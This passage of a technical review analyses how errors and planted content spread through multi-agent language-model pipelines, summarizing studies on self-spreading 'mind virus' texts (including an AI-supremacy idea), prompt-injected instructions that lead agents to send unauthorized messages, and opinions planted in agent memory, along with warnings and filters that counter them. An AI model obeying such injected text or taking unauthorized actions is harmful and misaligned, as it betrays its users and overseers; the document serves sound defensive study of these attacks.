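All of this assumes that adding a link doesn't weaken the existing ones. Niu and colleagues also consider the case where each agent can cause only *b* exposures in total, so adding recipients reduces what each one receives. The reproduction number is then *qb* in any network where every agent has at least one recipient.

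The proof uses the weight matrix, in which each column contains everything one agent passes on. Under a fixed budget, every column adds up to *qb*, so multiplying by the matrix scales the group's total by *qb*, whichever agents the change has reached. Adding links therefore spreads the same amount over more agents.

The layout can still affect how often outbreaks occur. In simulations with a fixed budget and a reproduction number of 1.2, 15.8% to 28.2% of runs had an outbreak, depending on the number of links. The threshold also doesn't determine how far a claim travels before it dies out.

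A sender can broadcast one message to ten agents as easily as to one, and each recipient reads the whole text, so a fixed limit on each sender's total influence seems unrealistic for most language-model pipelines. A limit on each receiver is more plausible, because an agent that reads more outputs usually gives each one less weight. If every row of the matrix adds up to the same number, that number is the spectral radius, and density again makes no difference. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* makes this assumption, with rows that add up to 0.9, so its hub and its voting group both have an inverse with a spectral radius of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

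Real agents probably fall between the two extremes. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.92 in the chain, where an agent reads one other, and 0.37 in the decentralized group, where it reads four. The four weaker links still added up to 1.48, about 60% more than the single link. Yang's agents behaved similarly when they had five neighbors. If this is typical, adding links strengthens loops, but less than in proportion to the number of links.

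### Six copies of Grok

Niu and colleagues then tested how extra links affect six copies of Grok-4.3. They linked each copy to two others in a ring, to four in a denser network, and to all five in a complete network. For each of 36 invented two-choice questions, they made one copy assert the wrong answer and counted how many of its neighbors adopted it.

| Neighbors | Neighbors converted, on average | Share of exposed neighbors converted |
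|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 |

The design guaranteed that the number of converts would rise in exact proportion to the number of neighbors, so this result is not strong evidence for fixed influence per link. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, and the prompt gave the false report a reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher number, and answered that it was unsure when they were equal. Only two of the six reliabilities were below 0.80, and each copy took each reliability equally often, so a third of exposed neighbors had to convert.

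The result therefore confirms that Grok-4.3 can compare two numbers consistently, but it isn't evidence about how readily agents believe ordinary errors. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a controlled instruction-following test. They also point out that it used one model and one family of networks, and that the networks differed in path length and clustering as well as in the number of links.

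On the 12 questions where the claim could spread until it stopped, an average of 20% of the other five copies eventually adopted it in the ring and 33% in both denser networks. With one exposure per link, the reproduction number is 0.67 in the ring and 1.33 and 1.67 in the denser networks. Both denser networks were therefore above the threshold of 1, but two-thirds of the other copies still never adopted the claim. An average of 33% is exactly what we would expect if the claim reached every copy whose private source was weak enough to lose, and the rest would have resisted in any network. In the ring, resistant copies sometimes blocked the claim from reaching a copy that could have adopted it.

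Using a threshold based on the average chance of adoption means treating each exposure as an independent random event. If some agents always resist a claim and others always accept it, a better way to predict its final reach is to identify the vulnerable agents and check whether a route connects them.

### Errors that grow below the threshold

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports reproduction numbers for six agents that exchanged answers for five rounds while under attack. It also gives an amplification factor, which is the agents' error rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first. Four steps separate those rounds, so if each step multiplied the errors by the reproduction number, we could predict the growth:

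| Arrangement | Reproduction number | Predicted growth | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Scale-free (a few agents have most of the links) | 1.21 | 2.14 | 1.45 |

Errors in the ring rose by 18%, although a reproduction number of 0.86 implies that they should have fallen by almost half. The error rate also includes new errors, which the reproduction number leaves out. If the same number of new errors appeared each round, the rate in the fifth round could be as much as 3.8 times the rate in the first, even though each individual error was dying out. A rising error rate therefore doesn't prove that the loop gain is above 1.

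New errors can't explain the other two rows, where the rate grew less than predicted. Those agents may have run out of other agents to convince. The paper's growth figures are also not all consistent. When the attacker corrupted the component that checks claims, the error rate rose by a factor of 1.84, from 0.089 in the first round to 0.164 in the fifth, but the paper gives an amplification factor of 1.45 for the same attack.

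### A spectral radius that couldn't be below 1

Liu's *Contagion Networks* reports that influence grows, but the growth comes from how the paper builds its matrix of "contagion coefficients". The main experiment used three DeepSeek agents, while a follow-up had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude evaluate each other's work. The follow-up's matrix had a spectral radius of 1.296, and the paper concludes that preferences cascade through the group.

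But the matrix always has 1s on its diagonal, so it equals *I* + *C*, where *C* contains only the coefficients between different agents. Adding *I* raises every eigenvalue by 1, so if *C* multiplies a pattern by 0.296, *I* + *C* multiplies it by 1.296. The spectral radius of *C* is therefore 0.296. If the coefficients were true handoff weights, a change would shrink to about 30% of its size with each handoff, and the loops would multiply its total by at most 1/(1 − 0.296), or about 1.42, for the main pattern.

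No coefficients could have produced a spectral radius below 1, so Liu's test of whether the true value is above 1 (reported *p* < 0.0001) was certain to succeed. A revised version of the paper also gives the spectral radius minus 1 and describes this as a measure that avoids the circularity. But the revision still classifies every group with a spectral radius above 1 as amplifying, which is the same as requiring the new measure to be above zero.

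A diagonal entry can be valid. In the model of Xie and colleagues, it is 1 − δ, the chance that an agent keeps a claim from one round to the next, and they estimate δ from data. A 1 on the diagonal would mean that agents keep everything they have absorbed. Even a weak loop would then make influence grow, because each round would add to a change that never fades. That is a strong assumption about memory, and Liu's experiment doesn't test it. The agents' preferences also couldn't keep growing, because they have to add up to 1 after every update.

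A control experiment in the revised paper also raises doubts about *C*. Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, which have no preferences to pass on. The average coefficient was 0.169, slightly higher than the 0.149 for real evaluators. Liu responds that the coin-flip matrix had a lower spectral radius, about 1.19. With three agents and that average, we would expect about 1.34 unless the coefficients were very uneven, so the 1.19 needs explaining before it can support the argument.

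Liu also ran three DeepSeek agents in a fully connected group, where the spectral radius of 1.391 was supposed to predict a cascade. Over 20 rounds, the entropy of the agents' preferences, which measures how evenly they were spread over the five strategies, fell by 0.9–1.6%. The agents began with equal preferences for all five strategies, which gives the highest possible entropy, so any change, even a random one, would have lowered it.

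## Where a fixed loss per handoff fails: saturation, self-copying text, tools and memory

Every estimate so far multiplies a change by some factor at each handoff. That works badly when a probability is already close to 0 or 1, when text causes the agents that read it to copy it, when an error changes form along the way, and when an agent takes an action or saves a note. All of these can happen in one run.

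### Probabilities that run out of room

In the earlier example with three agents per layer and weights of 0.5, a change grew by half with each layer. A dollar figure can grow like that, but the chance that an agent adopts a false claim can't exceed 1.

Suppose 0.5 is instead the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one agent that asserts it. An agent that reads three asserting agents resists all of them with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.875. The linear sum would give 1.5. If each of the three asserts the claim with probability *p*, and we treat them as independent, the chance for an agent in the next layer is

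1 − (1 − 0.5*p*)³

Starting from one agent that asserts the claim, the chances are:

| Handoffs | Linear sum | Independent chances | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

If agents are assumed to adopt the claim independently, the chance that each does so settles at 0.76, where it stays the same from one layer to the next. The exact figures are lower because agents in the same layer read the same three outputs, so they tend to adopt or miss the claim together. In one run in eight, no agent in the second layer adopts it, and then no later agent can. The exact chance peaks at about 0.61 and eventually falls by about 2% per layer as more runs lose the claim.

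Because of saturation, the weight we measure also depends on how common the claim already is. When the claim is rare, a small increase in one layer grows by half in the next. At the level of 0.76, an extra percentage point in one layer adds only about 0.57 of a point to the next. Testing with an error that most agents already make therefore gives a misleadingly low weight, because the same pipeline would amplify that error if it were rare.

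We can detect saturation by planting the claim in one, two and then three of an agent's inputs. Each additional input raises adoption by less, here from 50% to 75% and then 88%, whereas adoption would rise in equal steps if the weights added. Saturation can only make an effect level off, so it doesn't explain why fifty comments moved Hsu and colleagues' agents less than ten did.

### One source ignored, two believed

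A threshold has the opposite effect. An agent may ignore a claim from one source but believe it when two agree. If we measure each handoff separately, every weight comes out as zero. The walk sum then predicts that nothing will spread, even though two planted errors together can change everything downstream.

Suppose each agent reads three others and asserts a claim only if at least two of them do. If a share *p* of the sources assert it, independently of each other, the share among their readers is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Assuming that no two agents rely on the same sources, the claim spreads like this:

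| Starting share | After 1 handoff | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 88% | 96% |

The pipeline has no single rate of decline, because it removes a claim that starts in fewer than half of the agents and spreads one that starts in more than half. The switch from removal to spread is even more abrupt if the agents in a layer all read the same three outputs. Two wrong outputs then make every later layer entirely wrong, and two agents can easily pick up the same false figure from a shared document.

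The threshold can also apply to a message's strength. In Niu and colleagues' study, copies of Grok adopted a report only if its stated reliability was higher than that of their own source.

Tests that plant one error at a time will miss a threshold of either kind. Repeating them with the same error in two inputs, and with a stronger version of the error in one input, could reveal it.

### Text that its readers copy

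Ordinary errors weaken when agents summarize, correct or ignore part of what they read. But some text leads the agents that read it to pass it on. Each agent that adopts it writes a new copy for the next agent, so the copy after five handoffs can be as strong as the original. We need to know the chance *p* that the text survives one more handoff.

Along a single chain, the text survives *k* handoffs with probability *p*ᵏ, which still falls exponentially. If *p* is 0.5, about 3% of copies survive five handoffs. But an agent that adopts the text is affected in full, however far away the text started. If each carrier meets *m* new agents, the number of carriers is multiplied by *mp* at each handoff. This factor is like the reproduction number in the previous section, and the text can keep spreading when it is above 1.

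In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested text of this kind on language-model agents. In one experiment, six coding agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns each, and one of them began with instructions to spread an idea by direct message. Some ideas were mostly harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as AI supremacy over humans. The researchers counted an agent as an adopter only if its final notes clearly advocated the idea.

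The harmful ideas generally spread less well. Adoption was also much lower when the original agent could message only one teammate, which could then message the rest, because the idea usually failed at the second handoff. This drop may be larger than it would be for other texts, because the researchers had selected these texts for spreading well when the original agent could message everybody and do most of the persuading itself.

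In a second experiment with a much longer chain, two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then the software wiped their contexts, leaving only the files they had saved. An agent that had adopted the text then met a new agent. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at every step, each starting with an agent that had adopted the text at the step before. The rate they report is therefore *p*, the chance that the text survives one more handoff, not the share of the original influence that remains. For texts that asked agents to perform an action, this rate dropped slightly at the second handoff and then stayed roughly constant.

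Where an agent saved the text made a big difference:

| Agent carrying the text | New agent adopts it | Carrier fails to spread it | New agent doesn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| A later agent that saved it in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| A later agent that saved it in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent has its standing instructions in context from the start of each session, but it has to open other files to read them. About 88% of later carriers had saved the text in their standing instructions, so the average success rate for later handoffs is about 50%. At that rate, the text would make four handoffs along a single chain about 8% of the time, but it could spread through a large network if each carrier met more than two new agents. Most texts would probably spread less, because the researchers had selected these for spreading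 well.

### When the text survives but the message doesn't

Papadopoulos and colleagues also followed ideologies over ten handoffs. Some kept their content, but others kept spreading just as often while their content changed. One argument for American dominance turned into a message about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. A text about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent as real. Text that agents copied word for word changed less than text they retold.

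So we need to measure the survival of a text separately from the survival of its claim. If we counted only agents that still supported American dominance, we would conclude that the text had faded, although it was spreading as well as ever. But we would overestimate how far the original idea had travelled if we looked only at whether agents passed something on.

*p* also depends on the combination of model and message. In the coding team, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all resisted the AI supremacy text, while DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 32B were susceptible. But in the long chain, where the texts asked for an action, GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 were about equally susceptible, while Sonnet 4.6 still refused completely. Testing GPT-5.4 with only one of these kinds of message would have given the wrong idea of its susceptibility to the other.

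Agents with tasks to do spread the texts less, mainly because those carrying a text turned to their work and didn't pass it on. When the prompt presented the conversation as part of a social network, the agents treated each other's messages as less reliable and adoption fell substantially.

A short warning in an agent's standing instructions worked better than either, reducing adoption to almost nothing. The warning contained a description of self-spreading ideas and an instruction not to comply with them. The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts on Haiku agents that had the warning, and none got past one handoff. The warned agent often persuaded the carrier to remove the text from its own instructions.

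Such a warning could stop the spread even if only some agents have it. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and each carrier meets four new agents at random, so the number of carriers doubles each time. If a warned agent never adopts the text, warning just over half of the agents brings the growth factor from 2 to below 1.

One sign of self-copying text is that it keeps spreading after its source stops. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts and found roughly 2,000 that tried to get readers to pass something on. But a few accounts wrote most of the posts in each cluster they examined. When those accounts stopped, activity died out quickly in all but one cluster, where it lasted only a little longer. The agents were probably not spreading these messages much among themselves.

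### A hidden bias that fades

Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026), whose results look more like ordinary attenuation. The researchers gave the first agent in a chain of six a favorite number. Giving a language model certain favorite numbers makes it more likely to name certain animals, for reasons that researchers still debate. The agents discussed the number, and the researchers then asked each agent for its favorite animal. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal linked to the number, which were fewer than 1%.

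The table compares how often agents named the animal after discussing a number linked to it and after discussing a random number. A ratio of 1 means the link made no difference. All the agents used the same small Qwen model.

| Handoffs from the first agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Orangutan | 79.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
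| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Median of all ten animals | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The biggest loss usually came at the first handoff. The first agent had the number in its standing instructions, but the others only read about it in messages. For lions, the excess over 1 then shrank by about a third per handoff on average. The number of animals with a statistically significant effect fell to six after three handoffs, five after four and three after five.

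The bias probably faded faster than these ratios suggest. The agents that discussed random numbers also named the animals less often with distance, so both rates in each ratio were falling.

Weckbecker and colleagues also used numbers that made the model slightly more or less accurate on a quiz about common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, the average accuracy gap between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. Discussing a number at all seems to have lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. Average accuracy was always between 70% and 75%, compared with 78.7% for the model under neutral instructions without the conversation.

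Average adoption falls with distance both for a hidden bias and for self-copying text in a single chain, so we can't distinguish them by plotting the averages. We have to look separately at the agents that adopted the text. If the most distant of them hold it as strongly as the nearest, the text is copying itself at full strength, and the average falls only because the text is less likely to survive over longer distances.

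### From a number to a calculation to prose

An error can also survive in the conclusions drawn from it. In the Boeing example, the analyst calculated an 8.3% rise in costs from the false figure of $71.2 billion, which implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. With the true figure of $63.1 billion, costs would have fallen by 4%. The 13% error therefore made a fall look like a rise, which the writer then attributed to supply-chain trouble. Even if the reviewer deleted the cost figure and the percentage, that false explanation would remain.

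A handoff weight can describe the analyst's step, since each extra $1 billion adds about 1.5 percentage points to the growth rate. It is much less useful for the writer's step, because the story changes abruptly when growth crosses zero.

Singh and Pawar's survival figures count only the altered numbers, not conclusions based on them that remained after the numbers were gone. So although 61% of the altered numbers reached the end, a larger share probably influenced the report.

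They also tested how easy the altered figures were to detect at each stage, using two detectors. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o judged whether a claim was plausible. A separate program compared numbers with reference data.

| Text checked | GPT-4o | Program | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's draft | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
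| Reviewer's final copy | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Nearly all the decline came before the reviewer, which checked the text but barely changed it. This fits the paper's explanation that errors become harder to spot as numbers turn into calculations and then prose. But the paper seems to count a figure as undetected even if an agent left it out. In a second version of the pipeline, with a different model, about 39% of the altered figures no longer appeared in the final copy. Some of the 23.7% that neither detector found may have disappeared rather than become harder to spot.

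Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem even at the first stage, where the best of the five tested caught 87% of the altered figures. Models caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts. Without the filings, they had little basis for flagging a cost figure that was 13% too high but still plausible for a company of Boeing's size.

### Counting what escapes each check

Singh and Pawar then put a checking program after each of the first three agents. When the program found a wrong number, it passed a correction to the next agent. With these checks, 16.2% of the altered figures survived to the end, compared with 60.7% without any checks. A single check after the last agent left 58.4%, but no agent followed it to make corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

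The paper reports that 24.6% of errors escaped the first check, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third, and concludes that errors in prose are nearly impossible to recover. However, these percentages appear to use all 346 altered figures as the denominator, including those that were no longer in the text. The published margins of error also fit a sample of that size. If we assume that every figure a check caught was still present, we can correct for this:

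| Check after | Caught, out of all 346 | Still present in the text | Caught, out of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 44% |

Errors still become harder to catch once they are in prose, but about 56% of them escape the third check, not 89%.

Multiplying the three published escape rates gives 10.6%, which the paper compares with the 16.2% of figures that survived. A closer comparison is the 23.1% that escaped all three checks, more than twice the prediction. The first check missed 24.6% of the figures, and the two later checks together lowered that by only 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the rates assumes that each check misses errors independently, but here the later checks mostly missed the same errors as the first. The paper mentions numbers written in a different format or unit, which the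 program could fail to match at every check.

The same thing can happen with agents instead of checks. Suppose half of all errors survive every rewrite and the other half are lost at the first. Then 50% survive the first handoff and all of those survive every later one, so extrapolating from the first handoff would greatly exaggerate the decline. If the survival rate rises along a chain, some errors may be more durable than others. That would fit Ghafouri and Ferrara's result, where names outlasted percentages and most of the loss came early.

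When an error changes form, a search for the planted number can find nothing even though the conclusions of the matched runs differ. Comparing the conclusions as well, such as whether costs rose or fell according to each report, helps detect these errors.

### Actions happen or they don't

Suppose an agent cancels an order whenever its risk estimate exceeds 70. In two matched runs, the estimate is 69 without a planted error and 71 with it. The error's effect has faded to 2 points, but that is enough to cancel the order. Every later agent then reads, correctly, that the order was cancelled, so fact-checking won't weaken the effect.

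The same small shift would have almost no effect if the estimate were further from the threshold. If the estimate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5, raising its average from 68 to 70 increases the chance of cancellation from 34% to 50%, while raising it from 55 to 57 increases the chance from 0.1% to 0.5%. A weight measured on the estimate would be the same in both cases, so we also have to measure how often the action happens.

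*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked planted instructions up to the point where an agent acted on them, in 950 runs, including controls, on five models from 2024 and 2025. Each instruction asked the agent to send an unauthorized message and contained a unique code that software could find in the logs. In one test, an agent read a web page and saved a summary in shared memory, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report. Wang recorded four stages, based on where the code appeared: in what the first agent read (exposed), in what it saved (persisted), in what the second agent read (relayed), and in an outgoing action (executed).

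| Model used for both agents | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the loss occurred when the first agent wrote its summary. If GPT-5-mini had lost the same share at every stage and ended at 15%, it would have relayed the instruction in 28% of runs, almost twice the measured rate.

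The setup may partly explain the all-or-nothing pattern. Wang ran the models at temperature 0, so eight runs of one scenario are closer to one run repeated than to eight independent tests. The 15% for GPT-5-mini is three runs out of 20, with a confidence interval of 5% to 36%.

Averages also hid how consistent the models were within each scenario, so a single handoff weight for either GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek would be wrong in every scenario. GPT-4o-mini obeyed the planted instruction in 53% of unprotected runs overall, but it obeyed every time in three of the four text scenarios and never in the fourth. DeepSeek never obeyed when the instruction was already in stored memory (0 of 24 runs) but always did when the instruction arrived in a tool's results (8 of 8).

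An agent can also read an instruction without acting on it. In a smaller test with PDF documents, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the summary and read it. The code reached the second agent in all three runs, but that agent never acted on the instruction. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o-mini acted on the instruction in all three runs. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction exactly while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. Haiku saved no instructions when it wrote the summary, but when it read a summary by GPT-4o-mini, it obeyed an instruction in two of three runs. With three runs for each pairing, these results are only hints that paraphrasing can weaken an instruction without removing its code, and that an agent's resistance can depend on its role.

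A test that compares only the final reports could miss the effect, because in many compromised runs the agent completed its real task and then sent the unauthorized message. GPT-4o-mini typically sent it one step after reading the instruction, but DeepSeek sometimes took up to 12 steps. The software should therefore log every action until the run ends.

### Notes that outlast the run

Passing text through a file counts as one handoff, however long the file sits unread. If an agent saves a false claim, another agent can therefore read it word for word a thousand calls later, unless somebody edits the file or software summarizes it.

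One saved note can also cause many separate handoffs. If it has a 10% chance of changing each decision that relies on it, then over 20 independent decisions it has an 88% chance of changing at least one, and it changes two on average. Measuring its effect on a single decision would greatly underestimate its total effect.

In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) measured how one-sided opinions planted in an agent's memory affected its later answers about products, celebrity rumors, politics and public figures. On average over six models, 97.9% of answers supported the planted opinion, compared with 17.9% when the agents had clean memories. For GPT-5.5, the share rose from 41.8% to 91.0%. This increase was smaller partly because GPT-5.5 started closer to the 100% limit, another example of saturation, but it was still about 85% of the largest increase possible.

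The direction of the notes also mattered, so the effect didn't come merely from having a note on the topic. When GPT-5.4 mini summarized emails, favorable notes produced favorable summaries in 73–100% of cases, depending on the topic, and unfavorable notes produced unfavorable summaries in 93–100%. Favorable notes had less effect on GPT-5.5 in this task, producing favorable summaries in as few as 33% of cases for celebrities. But when GPT-5.5 drafted emails for users who had expressed no opinion, at least 93% of the drafts leaned toward the planted opinion.

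Knowing something about a topic seems to help agents resist a stored opinion. Seo and colleagues planted notes about 200 well-known conspiracy claims. Every answer agreed with the note when it rejected the claim, as the model already did, but only 28% agreed when it supported the claim. Replacing the familiar names with invented ones raised the 28% to 63%, probably because the model could no longer rely on what it knew. Background evidence may have helped Hsu and colleagues' agents re-anchor in a similar way.

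To measure the effect of memory, we have to carry the memory from one run into later tasks and compare the results with those from a clean copy. If we reset the memory after every run, we will find no lasting influence, whatever the agents saved.

Seo and colleagues also tested a filter that checks notes as the agent saves them. It caught 82.1% of the planted notes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. It caught 98.4% of planted notes about public figures but only 63.0% of those about politics. Each note that gets through can affect every later task in which an agent reads it, so missing one can do more harm than missing the same sentence in a message that one agent reads once.

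## Testing the estimate with planted errors, and using it

Handoff weights alone don't reveal whether a pipeline has thresholds, saturation or text that copies itself. To find out whether the estimate works, we can use it to predict the effects of errors in new tasks, then plant those errors and compare:

1. Divide the tasks into two sets, keeping tasks that share a source document in the same set.
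2. Measure every handoff weight on the first set, then freeze the weights.
3. For each task in the second set, calculate how much a planted error should change each agent's output, and save the predictions.
4. Plant the errors and measure the changes with matched runs, including a replica control.
5. Compare the predicted and measured changes at each distance.

The predictions in step 3 should start from the planted change alone. If we used the measured change in the analyst's output to predict the change in the writer's, we would be testing one handoff at a time, and errors in the weights couldn't build up as they do in a real forecast.

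It also helps to compare the estimate with a simple baseline, such as predicting the same average effect at every distance. If the estimate is no more accurate than the baseline, the graph isn't improving the predictions.

The pattern of misses can show what went wrong. If the measured effects are 20% below the predictions at every distance, the weight of the first handoff is probably too high. If the predictions are accurate near the source but increasingly too low further away, later agents may be reading the source directly through a handoff missing from the graph, or the text may be self-replicating.

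### Why three measurements aren't enough

The test should cover at least five handoffs in a true chain. With fewer, we can't tell exponential decline from decline to a floor, where part of the influence never fades. The three average shifts in Hsu and colleagues' recall study, for example, fit both:

| Handoffs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.078 | | | |
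| **Exponential** | 0.171 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| **Decline to a floor of 0.059** | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

The floor curve has three adjustable numbers, so its perfect fit to three measurements is not evidence that it is correct. Five handoffs give six measurements, which leaves three to test the curve. After five handoffs, the two predictions also differ by a factor of 2.5.

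Measuring the shift in distant agents takes the most runs. On the exponential curve, the shift after five handoffs is a seventh of its original size, but the ordinary variation between runs probably hasn't shrunk. Measuring the smaller shift with the same relative precision would take about 50 times as many runs as measuring the original one.

### One fitted rate can hide several

Even a long chain can mislead if we average different kinds of errors before fitting a curve. Suppose half of the planted errors are wrong names, which survive 90% of handoffs, and half are wrong percentages, which survive 30%:

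| Handoffs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Names** | 100% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| **Percentages** | 100% | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| **Average** | 100% | 60% | 45% | 38% | 33% | 30% |
| **Forecast from the first handoff** | 100% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |

Both kinds of error decline exponentially, but their average doesn't. The wrong percentages disappear early, so the surviving errors are mostly wrong names, and the average falls by a smaller fraction at each handoff. Decline to a floor is the extreme case, in which some errors don't fade at all.

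In *Network-distance decay of perceived online social support*, Takano, Yokotani and colleagues (2026) describe a similar curve among people. They studied Pigg Party, a Japanese app where users meet as avatars, and calculated how well one user's sense of being supported predicted another user's about five weeks later. From one to six steps apart, the association fell too slowly for a single exponential. A power curve, in which doubling the distance always divides the association by the same factor, fit better.

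This is weak evidence about influence, because the study was not an experiment. Takano and colleagues also had to estimate most users' scores from their activity in the app, with a model that explained only 12% of the variation in survey answers.

Their simulations are more useful here. They applied one rule for passing on support to several artificial networks of 5,000 members. A power curve fit better than an exponential in a network where a few members had very many links, but worse where everyone had about the same number. In the first network, influence from well-connected members faded more slowly than influence from the others, so the average combined many different rates of fading.

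If influence from source *s* declines as *A*ₛ*e*^(−κₛ*k*) over *k* steps, the observed curve is the average of these exponentials over all sources. When the starting sizes *A*ₛ are equal and the rates κₛ follow a gamma distribution with shape α and scale θ, that average is proportional to (1 + θ*k*)^(−α), which has a much longer tail than an exponential. A slowly falling curve therefore doesn't prove that influence from any individual source declines non-exponentially. It is safer to fit a separate rate for each kind of error and each starting agent, then average the predictions.

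### REPA: a test on six workflows

Yu and colleagues ran a test much like the one above, using a method they call REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). REPA splits each handoff weight into two parts. An assembly map describes how much a change in one output changes the receiver's full input, and a response map describes how much that change in the input changes the receiver's output.

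Suppose an error changes the analyst's output by 0.8, the writer's whole input by 0.4 and the writer's output by 0.2. The assembly part is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and the response part is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, so the handoff weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Keeping the parts separate shows whether a handoff is weak because other text diluted the error or because the receiver's output changed little in response to it.

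REPA scores four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Each map is therefore a small table, so a factual error in the input can predict a hallucination in the output. Because the scores have no direction and the maps contain no negative numbers, REPA can't represent routes whose effects cancel out, like those through the analyst and the skeptic in the earlier example.

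REPA predicts the final output by combining the maps along each route in the unrolled graph and adding the results. If the longest route has *L* handoffs, the sum is *I* + *W* + … + *W*ᴸ.

The same sum describes how mistakes in the model build up, because an unexplained change at one agent travels onward like a planted error. In a chain of four handoffs with weights of 0.6, if the model is off by 0.05 at each receiver, the prediction for the last agent can be off by 0.05 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216), or about 0.11. That is almost as large as the predicted influence of a 1-unit change, which is 0.13.

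Yu and colleagues tested REPA on a chain, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds, and a mesh. They used three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and questions from HotpotQA that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They fitted the maps on one set of questions, then used them to predict the change in the final output on another set.

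The table compares REPA with three methods that go straight from the planted error to the final output without following the graph. A rank correlation of 1 means a method put all the test conditions in the right order.

| Method | Rank correlation | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|
| One number for all errors | 0.04–0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| One number per kind of error | 0.09–0.44 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Direct regression, with links between kinds of error | 0.36–0.58 | 0.25–0.26 |
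| REPA | 0.83–0.85 | 0.22–0.24 |

REPA's linear model was good at predicting which errors would have the most effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. But its predictions of how large each effect would be were off by almost a quarter of the scale, only 0.02–0.03 better than direct regression.

REPA probably does better than the direct regression partly because its formula accounts for where the error entered, whereas the regression pooled all the starting points within a workflow. Errors in the shared task material reduced accuracy by 16–27 percentage points, compared with 2–4 points for errors that only one agent saw. Fitting a separate regression for each starting point would make the comparison fairer.

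The workflow mattered too. With Qwen2.5-14B, an error in the shared material reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

The scoring may also have inflated REPA's correlations, because the model that judged the changes was given a description of the planted error. Its instructions said not to treat the description as evidence, but the description may still have influenced its scores for both the fitting and the test questions. The comparison also covers only final outputs, so it doesn't show whether the predictions get worse with distance.

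Yu and colleagues repeated the test in ten subject areas and sets of questions. Rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81, and the average error in size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A good ranking did not reliably mean that the sizes were right. For questions about DNA, the correlation was 0.93 and the error was 0.02, but for photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82 and the error was 0.39.

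They settled on 100 measurements per agent as a practical default, but they chose that number using a measure of how many sentences two texts share. Scores from a judging model may need more or fewer measurements. The linear estimate may be good enough for deciding which handoff deserves attention. Running the pipeline and counting the errors that get through is a better way to learn how often a false figure reaches the published report.

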